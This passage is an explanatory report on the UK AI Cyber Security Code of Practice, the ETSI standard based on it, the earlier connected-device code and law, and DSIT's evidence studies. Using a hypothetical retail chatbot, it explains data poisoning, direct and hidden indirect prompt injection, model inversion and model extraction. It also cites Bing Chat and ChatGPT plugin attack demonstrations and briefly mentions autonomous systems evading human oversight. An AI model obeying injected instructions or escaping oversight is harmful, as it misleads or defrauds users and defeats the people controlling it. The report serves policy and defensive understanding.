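# The UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and the ETSI standard based on it

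## What the Code protects, and what kind of document it is

The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is a voluntary UK government document on protecting AI systems against attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and published it on 31 January 2025. Its thirteen principles run from the design of an AI system to its disposal. Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of them addressed to whoever builds the system, runs it or looks after its data.

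DSIT planned the Code as the first half of a pair. The second half was to be an international standard, and for that DSIT went to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members worldwide. The main steps were these:

- 2018: the UK government publishes a code of practice for connected consumer devices, the model for the later work on AI.
- November 2023: the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish guidelines for secure AI development. DSIT bases its draft on them.
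- 15 May 2024: DSIT opens a public consultation on a draft with twelve principles, under the title *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. It closes on 9 August.
- 31 January 2025: DSIT publishes the final Code, now with a thirteenth principle, and an implementation guide (the Guide).
- April 2025: ETSI publishes the requirements as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223.
- 8 December 2025: ETSI adopts them as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).
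- 22 July 2026: the government announces that it will divide DSIT's functions among other departments.
- 30 September 2026: deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it.

Since the break-up of DSIT, it has been a little unclear which department owns the Code. The UK government's fact sheet on the change, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and does not mention the cyber codes. The government's September newsletter, *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), names the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in its title, so cyber security policy has probably moved there. Whichever department owns the Code inherits DSIT's commitment to update it to mirror ETSI's text. The trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*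 (2026) that the update would come soon. In May 2026 the government's web page for the Code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no change since publication.

### How an attacker gets at an AI system

Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model from another company. The retailer has trained the model further on old customer chats and has written a system prompt, a standing set of instructions about tone and limits. When a customer asks a question, the system searches a folder of company documents (returns policies, product manuals, files from suppliers), adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question, and displays the model's answer. The chatbot can also look up orders and issue small refunds.

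One way to attack the chatbot is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious material to the data a model learns from. The attacker might open hundreds of chats over several months and mention in each that the retailer's helpline has a new number, which the attacker controls. Once the transcripts go into the next round of training, the chatbot may begin to give out that number. DSIT warns in the Code that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

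An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the model's training. The attacker puts instructions in a prompt, which is any input the model receives. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction into the chat window, such as an order to disregard the refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the instruction somewhere the model will read it later. A supplier's manual could contain, in white letters on a white page, an instruction to send customers to a false payment site. A customer who asks about a kettle would then trigger the attack without seeing the hidden text. This works because the system prompt, the manual and the question all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content it should only read.

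Some attackers try to learn about a model's training data or copy the model itself. Model inversion means inferring sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs, for instance by prompting it to reveal a customer's address from an old transcript. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data, perhaps by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. If the retailer sells hearing aids, confirming that a customer's record was in the data already discloses something about the customer. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to train a copy that behaves in much the same way. Limits on how fast outsiders can query the model, which DSIT gives as an example in provision 6.2, slow this down.

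*Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, sorts the novel attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion. Evasion means crafting an input so that a working model gets it wrong, as when a spammer misspells words to get past a filter. Of the attacks listed above, prompt injection is the most similar to evasion.

The system can also have ordinary software flaws. If the order lookup shows anyone's order to a visitor who changes a digit in the web address, or if an administrator's password leaks, a thief can take the customer data without attacking the model. Much of the Code deals with these risks, through access controls, patches, recovery plans and a published way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

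The Code's glossary defines data poisoning and model inversion, but not prompt injection or membership inference. Yet DSIT cites indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own code, and provision 3.1 recommends that organisations consider membership inference when they analyse threats. "Model obfuscation" is also listed among the distinctive risks of AI without explanation. The European Standard doesn't define the terms the Code leaves undefined either, though it refers readers to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST. A large AI developer with its own security team will hardly notice the missing definitions, but a small firm trying to work out what it has to defend against might.

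### Security, safety, and attacks carried out with AI

Most of the other things that can go wrong with the chatbot lie outside the Code. In the Call for Views, DSIT limited the work to cyber security risks *to* AI, excluding both safety and cyber security risks *from* AI. The Code therefore covers someone hijacking the retailer's chatbot, which is a failure of AI security. It doesn't cover the chatbot advising a customer to mix bleach with descaler when no attacker is involved, which is a failure of AI safety. Nor does it cover a criminal using another language model to write convincing emails to the retailer's staff, which is a cyber security risk from AI.

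In practice, security and safety overlap. A poisoned chatbot that gives dangerous advice is both insecure and unsafe, and DSIT itself called cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". Some measures also serve both purposes. Provision 2.6 requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. For the retailer, that might mean a cap on the refunds its chatbot can issue, which limits the damage whether an attacker has taken over the chatbot or the chatbot has made a mistake.

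DSIT kept the Code focused on security rather than safety when it finished the text. It replaced the word "safety" with "security" in what is now provision 2.5, as the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains. An organisation could therefore meet every provision and still release a system that resists attackers but harms its users.

The government does not always use "AI security" in the Code's sense. The AI Security Institute, the state body that evaluates advanced models, used to be called the AI Safety Institute. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work by the institute and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The announcement also covers loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight.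 Under the Code, loss of control is a matter of AI security only if an attacker causes it.

Within security, the Code applies to all AI technologies in every sector, and DSIT expressly included frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Code exempts academics who create and test systems purely for research, which DSIT describes as systems that nobody is going to deploy. A company that builds a model and uses it only in-house is still covered, as both its developer and its operator. It is less clear whether a company's experimental prototype is exempt, because it fits DSIT's description but its creators are not academics. Firms that resell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the Code.

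### From guidance to law

Several kinds of document appear in the Code's history, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Example | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The NCSC guidelines of 2023; the Guide | Nothing; it explains and advises |
| Voluntary code | The Code | Nothing, unless an organisation undertakes to follow it |
| Technical Specification | ETSI TS 104 223 | Those who claim to comply have to meet its requirements |
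| European Standard | ETSI EN 304 223 | The same for users; national standards bodies have to adopt it |
| Harmonised standard | EN 304 223 does not appear to be one | Still optional, but following it creates a presumption of compliance with an EU law |
| Law | The UK act on the security of connected devices | Everyone within its scope has to comply |

According to *Cyber security codes of practice*, DSIT's overview of the series, the department issues a code when it judges that industry is not doing enough about significant risks in an area. It expects organisations to treat the code as a minimum, and says codes may become "stepping stones" to international standards or domestic regulation. A voluntary code is therefore partly advance notice of what the government might later require. The device code, for example, led to an act of Parliament.

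The government blurred these categories on the day of the launch. Its press release, *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, promised British businesses a "world-first cyber security standard", but the government published a code that day. The Technical Specification came more than two months later.

When the Technical Specification later became a European Standard, standards bodies had to announce EN 304 223 by 31 March 2026 and publish or endorse it by 30 September. AI developers in the UK and France remained free to ignore it. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, the DSIT official Issy Hall expected organisations to refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements, and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. A supplier that signs a contract requiring the standard has to comply with it.

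Harmonised status would carry more weight, because a company could then cite the standard as evidence that it complies with an EU law. ETSI refers to the EU's AI Act in EN 304 223 to explain how the standard's roles correspond to those in the Act, but this cross-reference has no legal effect. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

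Some respondents to the Call for Views wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory in UK law at once. DSIT chose to concentrate on the global standard, citing the level of support for its plan. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. Any such changes would be separate from a decision to put the Code itself into law.

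### "Shall" and "should" in a voluntary text

The Code uses verbs the way standards bodies do. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a possibility. Because the Code is voluntary, its requirements apply only to organisations that want to say they follow it. DSIT wrote in the government response that those seeking to adhere to the Code are expected to meet at least all the "shall" requirements. "Shall" is also the strongest verb in the European Standard, because ETSI does not allow "must" in its documents except in direct citation.

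The Code requires the retailer to test its chatbot before launch (*shall*) and recommends that it use independent security testers with the right skills (*should*). The retailer can therefore test the chatbot with its own staff and still claim to follow the Code. Under Provision 2.7, which uses both verbs, an organisation that works with an outside provider *shall* carry out due diligence and *should* ensure that the provider adheres to the Code.

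A single word can therefore decide whether a measure is optional, and DSIT's documents use different words for one provision. According to the government response, provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring of infrastructure, changed from "should" to "shall" after feedback. But the published Code and EN 304 223 both use "should", so anyone relying on the response alone would mistake a recommendation for a requirement.

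The "shall" provisions also vary in how firm they are. Developers shall provide security updates "where possible". They shall apply "proportionate" protections to confidential training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Operators shall apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two organisations could comply with provisions like these and still have quite different levels of protection.

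### One code in a set of five

The Code is one of five cyber security codes published by DSIT, which are meant to be used in combination under what DSIT calls a modular approach. According to DSIT's overview, every organisation that relies on digital services should aim to follow the Cyber Governance Code, which is for boards and directors, and to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government certificate for five basic technical controls. Suppliers of software, or of products that contain software, should also follow the Software Security Code. The other three codes cover AI, connected consumer devices, and apps and app stores.

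DSIT describes the AI Code as an "addendum" to its *Software Security Code of Practice*, which covers general software practice and is meant to be read in parallel with DSIT's other codes. The *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, which describes itself as the foundational code of the set, should also apply to anyone who adopts the AI Code. The AI Code is therefore brief on some large subjects. Provision 7.1, for example, requires developers and operators to follow secure software supply chain processes without giving further detail.

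The AI Code came out before the two codes it supplements, so for the first few months its readers had only drafts of them. Deloitte's *Secure by design* dates the governance code to April 2025, and the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes New Software and Cyber Security Codes of Practice* dates the software code to 7 May.

The governance, software and AI codes apply to the company that made the retailer's language model, as does Cyber Essentials. The AI Code also applies to the retailer, because it covers organisations that only deploy AI, and this retailer has trained the model further, which makes it a developer as well. The retailer might reasonably think otherwise, since DSIT's overview directs people to the AI Code if the technology they *create* includes AI. A small share of respondents to the Call for Views had already complained that the number of codes and the modular approach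 confused them. DSIT answered that it was working with other officials on a consistent message for industry.

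## The 2018 code for connected devices and its path to law

Of DSIT's five cyber codes, the one for consumer devices is the oldest and the only one that has led to a law. In the Call for Views, DSIT listed that law first among its earlier work on making technology "secure by design". The AI Code has followed the same route so far, but its requirements are of a different kind, which would make a law on AI security harder to write and enforce.

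### Shared passwords and silent manufacturers

Manufacturers used to ship many connected devices (the "Internet of Things", or IoT) with the same default username and password on every unit, such as "admin" for both, and left buyers to change them. Someone who looked up the defaults for a baby monitor could log in to any unit whose owner had not changed them. Many companies gave security researchers no contact address for reporting flaws, and buyers often could not find out how long a device would receive updates.

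Poorly secured devices also put people other than their owners at risk. Attackers can take over large numbers of them and flood a website with traffic until it fails (a distributed denial-of-service attack). A camera used in such an attack may keep working normally, so its owner has little reason to pay extra for a safer one.

The government responded with the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), published by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which then ran cyber security policy. DCMS released a draft in March 2018 and the final text on 14 October. A product security specialist from the mobile phone industry wrote the draft. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, by the same specialist, describes how the draft came out of work with DCMS, with comments from the NCSC and the data protection regulator.

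The code has thirteen guidelines. DCMS put the guidelines on default passwords, vulnerability disclosure and software updates first because it expected them to bring the largest short-term benefits. The other ten cover secure storage of passwords and keys, encrypted communication, closing unused ports and services, detecting tampered software, personal data, resilience to power and network failures, monitoring for anomalies, data deletion by the owner, ease of installation, and input validation.

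Some of DCMS's reasons for choosing voluntary guidelines over regulation can be inferred from the code, although the department did not argue for that choice there. Supply chains for devices cross borders and involve many component makers, and several industry and standards bodies were already writing recommendations. DCMS wanted to support that work and hoped that later trustmark schemes would align with the code. It kept the guidelines "outcome-focused, rather than prescriptive" so that companies could choose their own technical solutions. It also promised a review at least every two years, and a law is harder to revise that often.

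DSIT was more explicit about AI, writing in 2024 that it needed to understand the evidence more fully before advancing regulation. It also thought, "based on previous work", that international consensus on baseline requirements was essential. That work presumably includes the device code.

### Three legal duties

ETSI turned the code into a Technical Specification, TS 103 645, in 2019 and into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (the PSTI Act), which lets ministers set security requirements by regulation. According to a timeline from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, the government released the text of the requirements on 29 April 2023 and gave industry twelve months to prepare. A minister signed the final version, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security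 Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), that September, and it took effect on 29 April 2024.

In its response to the Call for Views, techUK attributed the law to "a lack of adherence" to the voluntary code and said the whole process took about eight years. The law came into force five and a half years after the final code, so techUK was probably including the preparatory work.

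The regulations cover only the three subjects that DCMS had put at the top of the code, and their requirements on two of them are weaker than the code's.

| Subject | The 2018 code | The law since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique for each device, with no reset to a universal default | Unique for each product or set by the user; a unique password must not be guessable, as "password1", "password2" and so on would be |
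| Reports of flaws | A public contact point, and timely action on what people report | A public contact point, and a statement of when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and status updates |
| Updates | Secure and timely updates, and a published minimum support period with reasons for its length | A published support period with an end date, which the manufacturer may extend but not shorten |

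The password rule requires changes to the device itself, while the rules on flaws and updates mostly require manufacturers to publish information. A manufacturer that publishes a contact address but fixes flaws slowly, or that promises only six months of updates, has probably complied. DCMS had cited ninety days as the usual limit for dealing with a reported flaw, but the regulations contain no such limit. The other ten guidelines stayed voluntary, except the one on personal data, which restated companies' existing duties under data protection law.

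The European Standard, EN 303 645, is not compulsory, but a manufacturer counts as compliant with the law if it follows the four matching provisions. For reports of flaws, it can follow parts of an ISO standard instead. The regulations refer to the June 2020 edition of EN 303 645, so a newer edition does not change the law until ministers amend the regulations.

The manufacturer draws up a statement that, in its own opinion, it has met the requirements, and keeps a copy for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. No outside body has to test the product. Some products are exempt, including laptops, medical devices and, in Great Britain, motor vehicles. Ministers must publish a review of the regulations by the end of April 2029.

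### Strong powers, so far little used

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the law and describes its powers in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). OPSS can order a business to correct a failing or stop selling a product, and it can order a recall if it thinks those steps are not enough. It can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline. It needs to establish the breach only on the balance of probabilities and does not have to go through the criminal courts, but ignoring an order is an offence that OPSS can prosecute. A business has 28 days to appeal to a tribunal, and an appeal suspends the order or penalty until the tribunal decides.

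In practice OPSS has relied mainly on advice. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 manufacturers' vulnerability disclosure policies in the year to March 2026. Its staff bought smart locks, plugs, thermostats and children's devices to see whether they complied. Where they found failings, OPSS helped the business correct them. It described the year's work partly as building evidence for future enforcement.

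OPSS publishes details of every formal notice it serves. Its two half-yearly lists for April 2025 to March 2026 have headings only for construction products and product safety. So OPSS probably served no notice under the device law in that year, unless it listed one under product safety.

### Labels in other countries

Abroad, the standard spread largely through labels that tell shoppers how secure a device is. Singapore's label has four levels. A Level 1 product meets the top three requirements of EN 303 645, which match the three duties in UK law, and a Level 2 product meets all the standard's mandatory requirements. For Level 3, an approved laboratory also examines the software, and for Level 4 it then tries to break into the device. By October 2025 the country had labelled more than 800 products, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United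 Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025).

The label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need Level 1. A minister announced in March 2026 that home routers would need Level 2 by 2027, as The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026) reports. The UK, by contrast, still has the three duties it began with. Singapore's scheme also led to a national standard and then to work on an international framework for such labels, ISO/IEC 27404, according to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine.

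Finland and Germany introduced labels too. BSI, the German cyber security agency, bases its label for smart consumer devices on EN 303 645. Germany and Singapore recognise each other's labels, and in October 2024 they extended this arrangement to routers. Singapore made similar arrangements with Finland and South Korea.

Finland ended its scheme on 31 July 2025. The Singapore agency reports this in a footnote without giving a reason, but an EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, was by then superseding national labels. The Act requires manufacturers to report and patch vulnerabilities (Telecompaper, *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*), which goes well beyond the British duty to publish a contact point. Its first major obligations took effect on 11 September 2026 (Baldock, 2026, *The devices you can't patch*), and the rest follow in December 2027.

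The UK came late to mutual recognition, and its agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended regulations, in force since 4 December 2025, treat a product as compliant with UK law if it has Japan's JC-STAR STAR-1 label or any level of Singapore's label. Singapore offers products that comply with UK law only a simplified application for Level 1 of its label. This is probably because the UK has no label of its own, so a foreign authority has little to recognise beyond the manufacturer's opinion of its own product.

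In October 2025 the UK, Singapore and nine other countries launched the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* predicted that more and more markets would accept devices that meet shared standards. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) is more cautious, describing an "intention to consider a common approach". Finland is a member even though it has given up its label. The United States and China are not members.

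The Singapore and German labels refer to ETSI's standard, and neither agency mentions the British code as a basis for its scheme. If DSIT wanted other countries to adopt its AI requirements, it had good reason to go to ETSI again.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both codes have thirteen headings, use "shall" and "should", and name the parties mainly responsible. The AI code took about ten months to go from final text to European Standard at ETSI, while the device code took twenty. Some of the device code's measures also suit AI systems. A published way to report flaws, regular updates, minimal permissions and input checks make as much sense for the retailer's chatbot as for a doorbell.

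But a doorbell is largely finished when it leaves the factory. The manufacturer may update its software, yet OPSS can buy one, test it and expect much the same result from the rest of the batch. The chatbot may change every week because the model's developer releases a new version, the retailer rewrites the system prompt, or an employee adds a supplier's manual to the document folder. Any of these changes could create a vulnerability that last week's test did not find. In the 2024 draft of the Code, DSIT recommended that developers treat a major system update as a new version of the model and test it again, which would cover a new model release but probably not an added manual.

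The contrast is weaker for models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot patch copies running on other people's computers, much as a manufacturer cannot patch a device that has no way of receiving updates. DCMS wanted such devices to be replaceable and buyers to know how long replacement support would last. Users of a downloaded model could benefit from similar information.

Responsibility for a device is also easier to assign. The 2018 code also addresses service providers, app developers and retailers, but defines the manufacturer as whoever assembles the final product, wherever the parts come from. The law places the three security duties on that manufacturer. Importers and distributors must also act on failures, so OPSS has someone in the UK to pursue when the manufacturer is abroad.

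Nobody assembles the chatbot in quite this sense, because the company that made the language model does not know which documents the retailer has connected to it, and the retailer cannot inspect all the data used to build the model. DSIT's draft responded by making the parties inform and check each other. Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell operators about it, and operators have to assess the security of outside model providers. When a British firm uses a foreign model over the internet, there may also be no importer for a regulator to turn to.

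The comparison is weakest on testing. An inspector can check for a shared password by comparing two units of the same product, and can check the duties on contact points and support periods online. Much of the AI Code, however, covers an organisation's internal practices. The draft requires a staff awareness programme with content reviewed at least every six months, threat modelling, an incident management plan and an audit trail for models and datasets. An assessor cannot see any of this by using the chatbot. They would have to read internal documents and interview staff, and might still learn only that a plan exists. Tests of the system itself are less conclusive than a password check, because a chatbot that resists a thousand prompt injections may fail against the next one.

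If ministers handled the AI code as they did the device code, and put into law the few requirements that a regulator can check from outside, they would probably choose requirements such as a public process for reporting vulnerabilities and a clear statement to users about where their data goes. Both would be useful, but neither would stop someone from poisoning the retailer's training data.

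## The evidence gathered in 2023 and 2024

DSIT based its draft of the AI Code on guidelines the NCSC published in November 2023. It also commissioned four studies: an assessment of the risks to AI systems, a mapping of existing research, a review of other organisations' recommendations, and a telephone survey of businesses. The studies found many ways to attack an AI system and little preparation among the businesses that use one. They provide much less evidence on how often such attacks happen or whether the measures in the draft would stop them.

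### The NCSC's guidelines

The NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* are advice for companies that provide AI systems, whether they build from scratch or on top of someone else's model. The NCSC and its US counterpart wrote them with 21 other agencies and a group of industry experts. The guidelines have four parts, on secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and DSIT arranged its draft in nearly the same way. It also kept some of the wording. Principle 1 of the draft, on raising staff awareness of threats and risks, is the first item in the law firm Reed Smith's outline of the guidelines.

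The guidelines contain no requirements, so nobody could strictly comply with them. The NCSC described their contents as "suggested behaviours" in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. DSIT's draft prints passages from the guidelines beside its own provisions, which makes the difference easy to see. In the NCSC's passage on threat modelling, the exercise *could* include the effects on users and wider society if an attacker compromises part of the system. In DSIT's provision 3.1, Developers and System Operators *shall* model the threats to their system. The retailer with the chatbot can take what it likes from the NCSC's passage, but to comply with the provision it must have a threat model, which an auditor can ask to see.

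The NCSC wrote its guidelines mainly for providers of AI systems, so a retailer and the company that made its language model could each assume that a task belonged to the other. DSIT therefore named the responsible party in most provisions.

DSIT put the guidelines' international backing at 18 countries in the Call for Views and at 19 "international partners" in the final Code. Both figures can be right. The NCSC lists signatories from 18 countries, including the UK. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), counts 23 agencies from those countries, of which one is British and three are American. The other 19 are probably the Code's "international partners", though DSIT does not explain its figure.

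### Many weaknesses, few real attacks

The accountancy firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out DSIT's risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They reviewed academic papers and, separately, government and industry reports, with a cut-off of 10 February 2024. They then listed the vulnerabilities they found at each stage of a system's life and described how an attacker could exploit each one.

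The team labelled 11 of the list's 32 entries as specific to AI, 6 as ordinary software flaws and 15 as both. About two-thirds would therefore be familiar to security engineers, which fits DSIT's decision to treat the AI Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software. The labels are a bit unreliable, though. The team's rule was that a vulnerability is specific to AI only if it would not exist without AI, yet it put insider threats in that group, even though employees stole data before machine learning existed.

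The team declined to rank the vulnerabilities because it thought any ranking would be subjective and found no literature to support one. This is defensible, but it left DSIT with little basis for saying which protections matter most. DCMS had put three priorities at the top of the device code. The AI Code instead follows the life of a system from design to disposal, and a small firm that can afford only a few measures gets no advice on where to start.

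The assessment also includes case studies (23 according to its summary, 22 in its table). In most of them, researchers or a company's own testers carried out the attack to show that it would work. Two resemble the hidden instructions in the retailer's product manual. In 2023, researchers showed that a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat extract personal data from its user. The other demonstration used a malicious website and ChatGPT's plugins to steal a user's conversation history.

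Only five of the 22 cases seem to involve someone with bad intentions:

- Two people in China got past a tax office's facial recognition system by feeding it false video, and used fake invoices to obtain $77 million.
- A man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims with the State of California and collected at least $3.4 million. He wore wigs in the photographs on forged driving licences and again in the selfies that the identity-checking software compared with them.
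- Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, and so stole data from developers' computers.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.
- Someone flooded a virus-sharing service with altered samples of one family of ransomware.

None of these attackers used prompt injection, copied a model or extracted its training data. The PyTorch case was a software supply chain attack that could have hit any other kind of software. Tay and perhaps the ransomware samples are examples of data poisoning, so at least that threat had occurred outside the laboratory.

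The team tried to make up for the shortage of cases with interviews, but only 7 of the 17 organisations it invited took part. Of the seven, five were clients of Grant Thornton and two were experts. Only one client, a global bank, had deployed AI beyond standard tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. None of the five clients had a plan for responding to an attack on an AI system. This suggests that such plans may be uncommon, but five companies are too few to generalise from.

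### Defences that nobody had tested in use

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, written for DSIT by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, maps the research. They screened about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 in full, of which 323 were academic papers. Much of the research on attacks assumed unrealistically strong attackers. About 60% of the papers assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, whereas someone attacking the retailer's chatbot from outside would see only its answers. A quarter assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with the model's training.

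Most of the academic work also dealt with image recognition, where attacks are unusually easy to generate. DSIT concluded from its research as a whole that vulnerabilities and threats are "broadly similar" across AI technologies, which supports its choice of a single code for all of them. Academic work mostly about images is a narrow basis for that conclusion. The risk assessment adds little support because it groups vulnerabilities by lifecycle stage rather than by type of AI.

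Research on defences had similar limits. The most widespread method, adversarial training, exposes a model to malicious inputs during training so that it learns to resist them. It had given promising results on academic datasets. Other methods are mathematically proven to work against attacks up to a certain strength, but they make the model less accurate in normal use and lengthen training by several orders of magnitude, even for small models. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found no study that had tested a defence "in the wild" and no evidence that anyone had deployed these methods. They predicted that most defences would underperform once millions of people used the systems. But they relied on public sources, and a company with a working defence may prefer not to describe it.

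*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) reviewed what governments, companies and researchers advise organisations to do, and found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources. It also collected 23 reported attacks and demonstrations against AI systems in use. Fewer than 30% of these were real incidents. For each report, Garraghan checked what remedy it proposed.

| What the reports offered as a remedy | Share |
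|---|---|
| A way to detect or fix the problem, with a test of whether it worked | 7% |
| A remedy inferred from academic work on similar models | 26% |
| A remedy without supporting evidence | 27% |
| No remedy | 40% |

One of the few tested remedies, from the PyTorch case, was to make sure that the correct software components were installed. For attacks specific to AI, the advice was often vague. Against model theft, for instance, some frameworks list at least 16 general measures without explaining how they would stop someone who copies a model by querying it. Garraghan points out that encryption cannot prevent this kind of copying, because the model has to give its users a meaningful answer.

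He also found that the main frameworks overlap heavily and that several cite each other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. This matters for the draft because DSIT used his review to list supporting publications under its principles. Principle 6, on infrastructure, has six, including a 2023 NCSC publication, presumably the guidelines from which DSIT wrote the draft. Principle 11, on security updates, has one, and Principle 10, on communication with end-users, has none.

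Garraghan had a commercial interest in the subject. He runs Mindgard, an AI security company, and his report predicts growing use of AI security products. But his complaints about thin evidence are more credible because they do little to help sell such products.

### What 350 businesses said

The fourth study measured what businesses were doing. IFF Research, a market research company, telephoned them between 10 January and 13 February 2024 and asked for the person responsible for cyber security. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) reports on 350 interviews with businesses that used AI or planned to, 50 in each of seven groups: manufacturing, wholesale and retail, information and communication, finance and insurance, professional and technical services, health and social work, and a combined group of utilities, waste and transport. DSIT chose sectors where it expected high use of AI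 or where a successful attack could do the most damage to society.

According to DSIT's technical report, *AI cyber security survey* (2024), IFF bought 21,000 business records from a commercial database and called 10,924 of the businesses. The response rate was 3% of all the businesses called, or 16% of the 2,193 that gave a definite outcome. Nearly half of those 2,193 did not qualify because they had no plans for AI, and excluding them raises the rate to about 31%. The mix of businesses is a larger problem than the response rate. DSIT deliberately oversampled medium and large businesses and did not weight the answers because the sample was too small. It accepts that the results are not representative of UK businesses.

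| Answer | Businesses asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has security practices specifically for its AI | 239 using AI | 40% |
| Has no such practices | 239 using AI | 47% |
| Does not know | 239 using AI | 13% |
| Took at least one step in the past year to identify cyber risks | All 350 | 78% |
| Has a formal policy on cyber risks | All 350 | 72% |

Even the 40% looks like an overestimate, because 29% of the businesses that said they had AI-specific practices, or intended to have them, did not know what these were when IFF asked. The most common concrete answer was "firewalls for AI", at 27%, followed by keeping personal data from third parties, at 19%. Businesses that had bought AI off the shelf were less likely to have specific practices (31%) than those that had outsourced its development (63%), although the second group included only 35 businesses.

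The difference between 78% and 40% probably overstates how badly businesses neglect AI, because the two questions were not equivalent. For general practice, any one of six listed measures counted, including risk assessments and staff tests. For AI, respondents had to have practices "explicitly regarding" the technology. A firm that covers ChatGPT in its ordinary risk assessment could truthfully answer no, and about 10% of those without AI-specific practices, or plans for any, gave more or less this explanation. However, the sample was more careful about security than British business in general. In the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2023, only 51% of businesses had taken at least one step to identify risks.

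The answers about suppliers may be the best argument for a code. Of the 350 businesses, 39% had no specific expectations about the security AI companies should build into their products, and another 33% were unsure. If a business does not know what security to ask for, the company that makes its model has little commercial reason to provide it. A published list of minimum requirements could give businesses something to ask for, even if nobody is certain how well each requirement works.

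DSIT gives figures on actual attacks only for businesses that had outsourced their AI development. Of these, 11% had found a vulnerability without suffering a breach, and 4% had suffered a breach. The group was so small that 4% is one or two businesses.

### Enough for a voluntary code

In its response to the consultation, DSIT wrote that its evidence base showed "clear risks" to AI security. The studies support that claim by showing that determined people can make AI systems leak data or misbehave. They do not show how likely this is to happen to a given business, or how much it would lose.

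In the Call for Views, DSIT summarises the research more confidently than the studies do. It acknowledges that only a few of the case studies were real incidents, but it quotes Garraghan on the need for new recommendations and leaves out how rarely anyone had tested the existing ones. It also omits the Belfast team's criticism of laboratory research.

Going ahead was still reasonable. Companies rarely publicise attacks and may not notice them, and Garraghan thought the true number was probably higher than the reported one. Waiting for better data could also have meant adding security to systems already in use, which is harder, as the NCSC's chief executive had warned in June 2023. Many of the draft's provisions, such as access controls, security updates and recovery plans, are established practice for other software and do not depend on research about AI.

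The case is weakest for measures against attacks specific to AI. For example, developers can limit how many questions a user may ask, to make a model harder to copy. The number of questions needed to copy a model varies between models, so nobody can say in general where the limit should be. DSIT recommended that developers consider such limits but did not set a figure. This recommendation is reasonable in a voluntary document, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it.

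The four studies also do not estimate what compliance would cost. DSIT used the Call for Views to request those figures from the companies that would have to pay.

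## The 2024 draft and what the consultation changed

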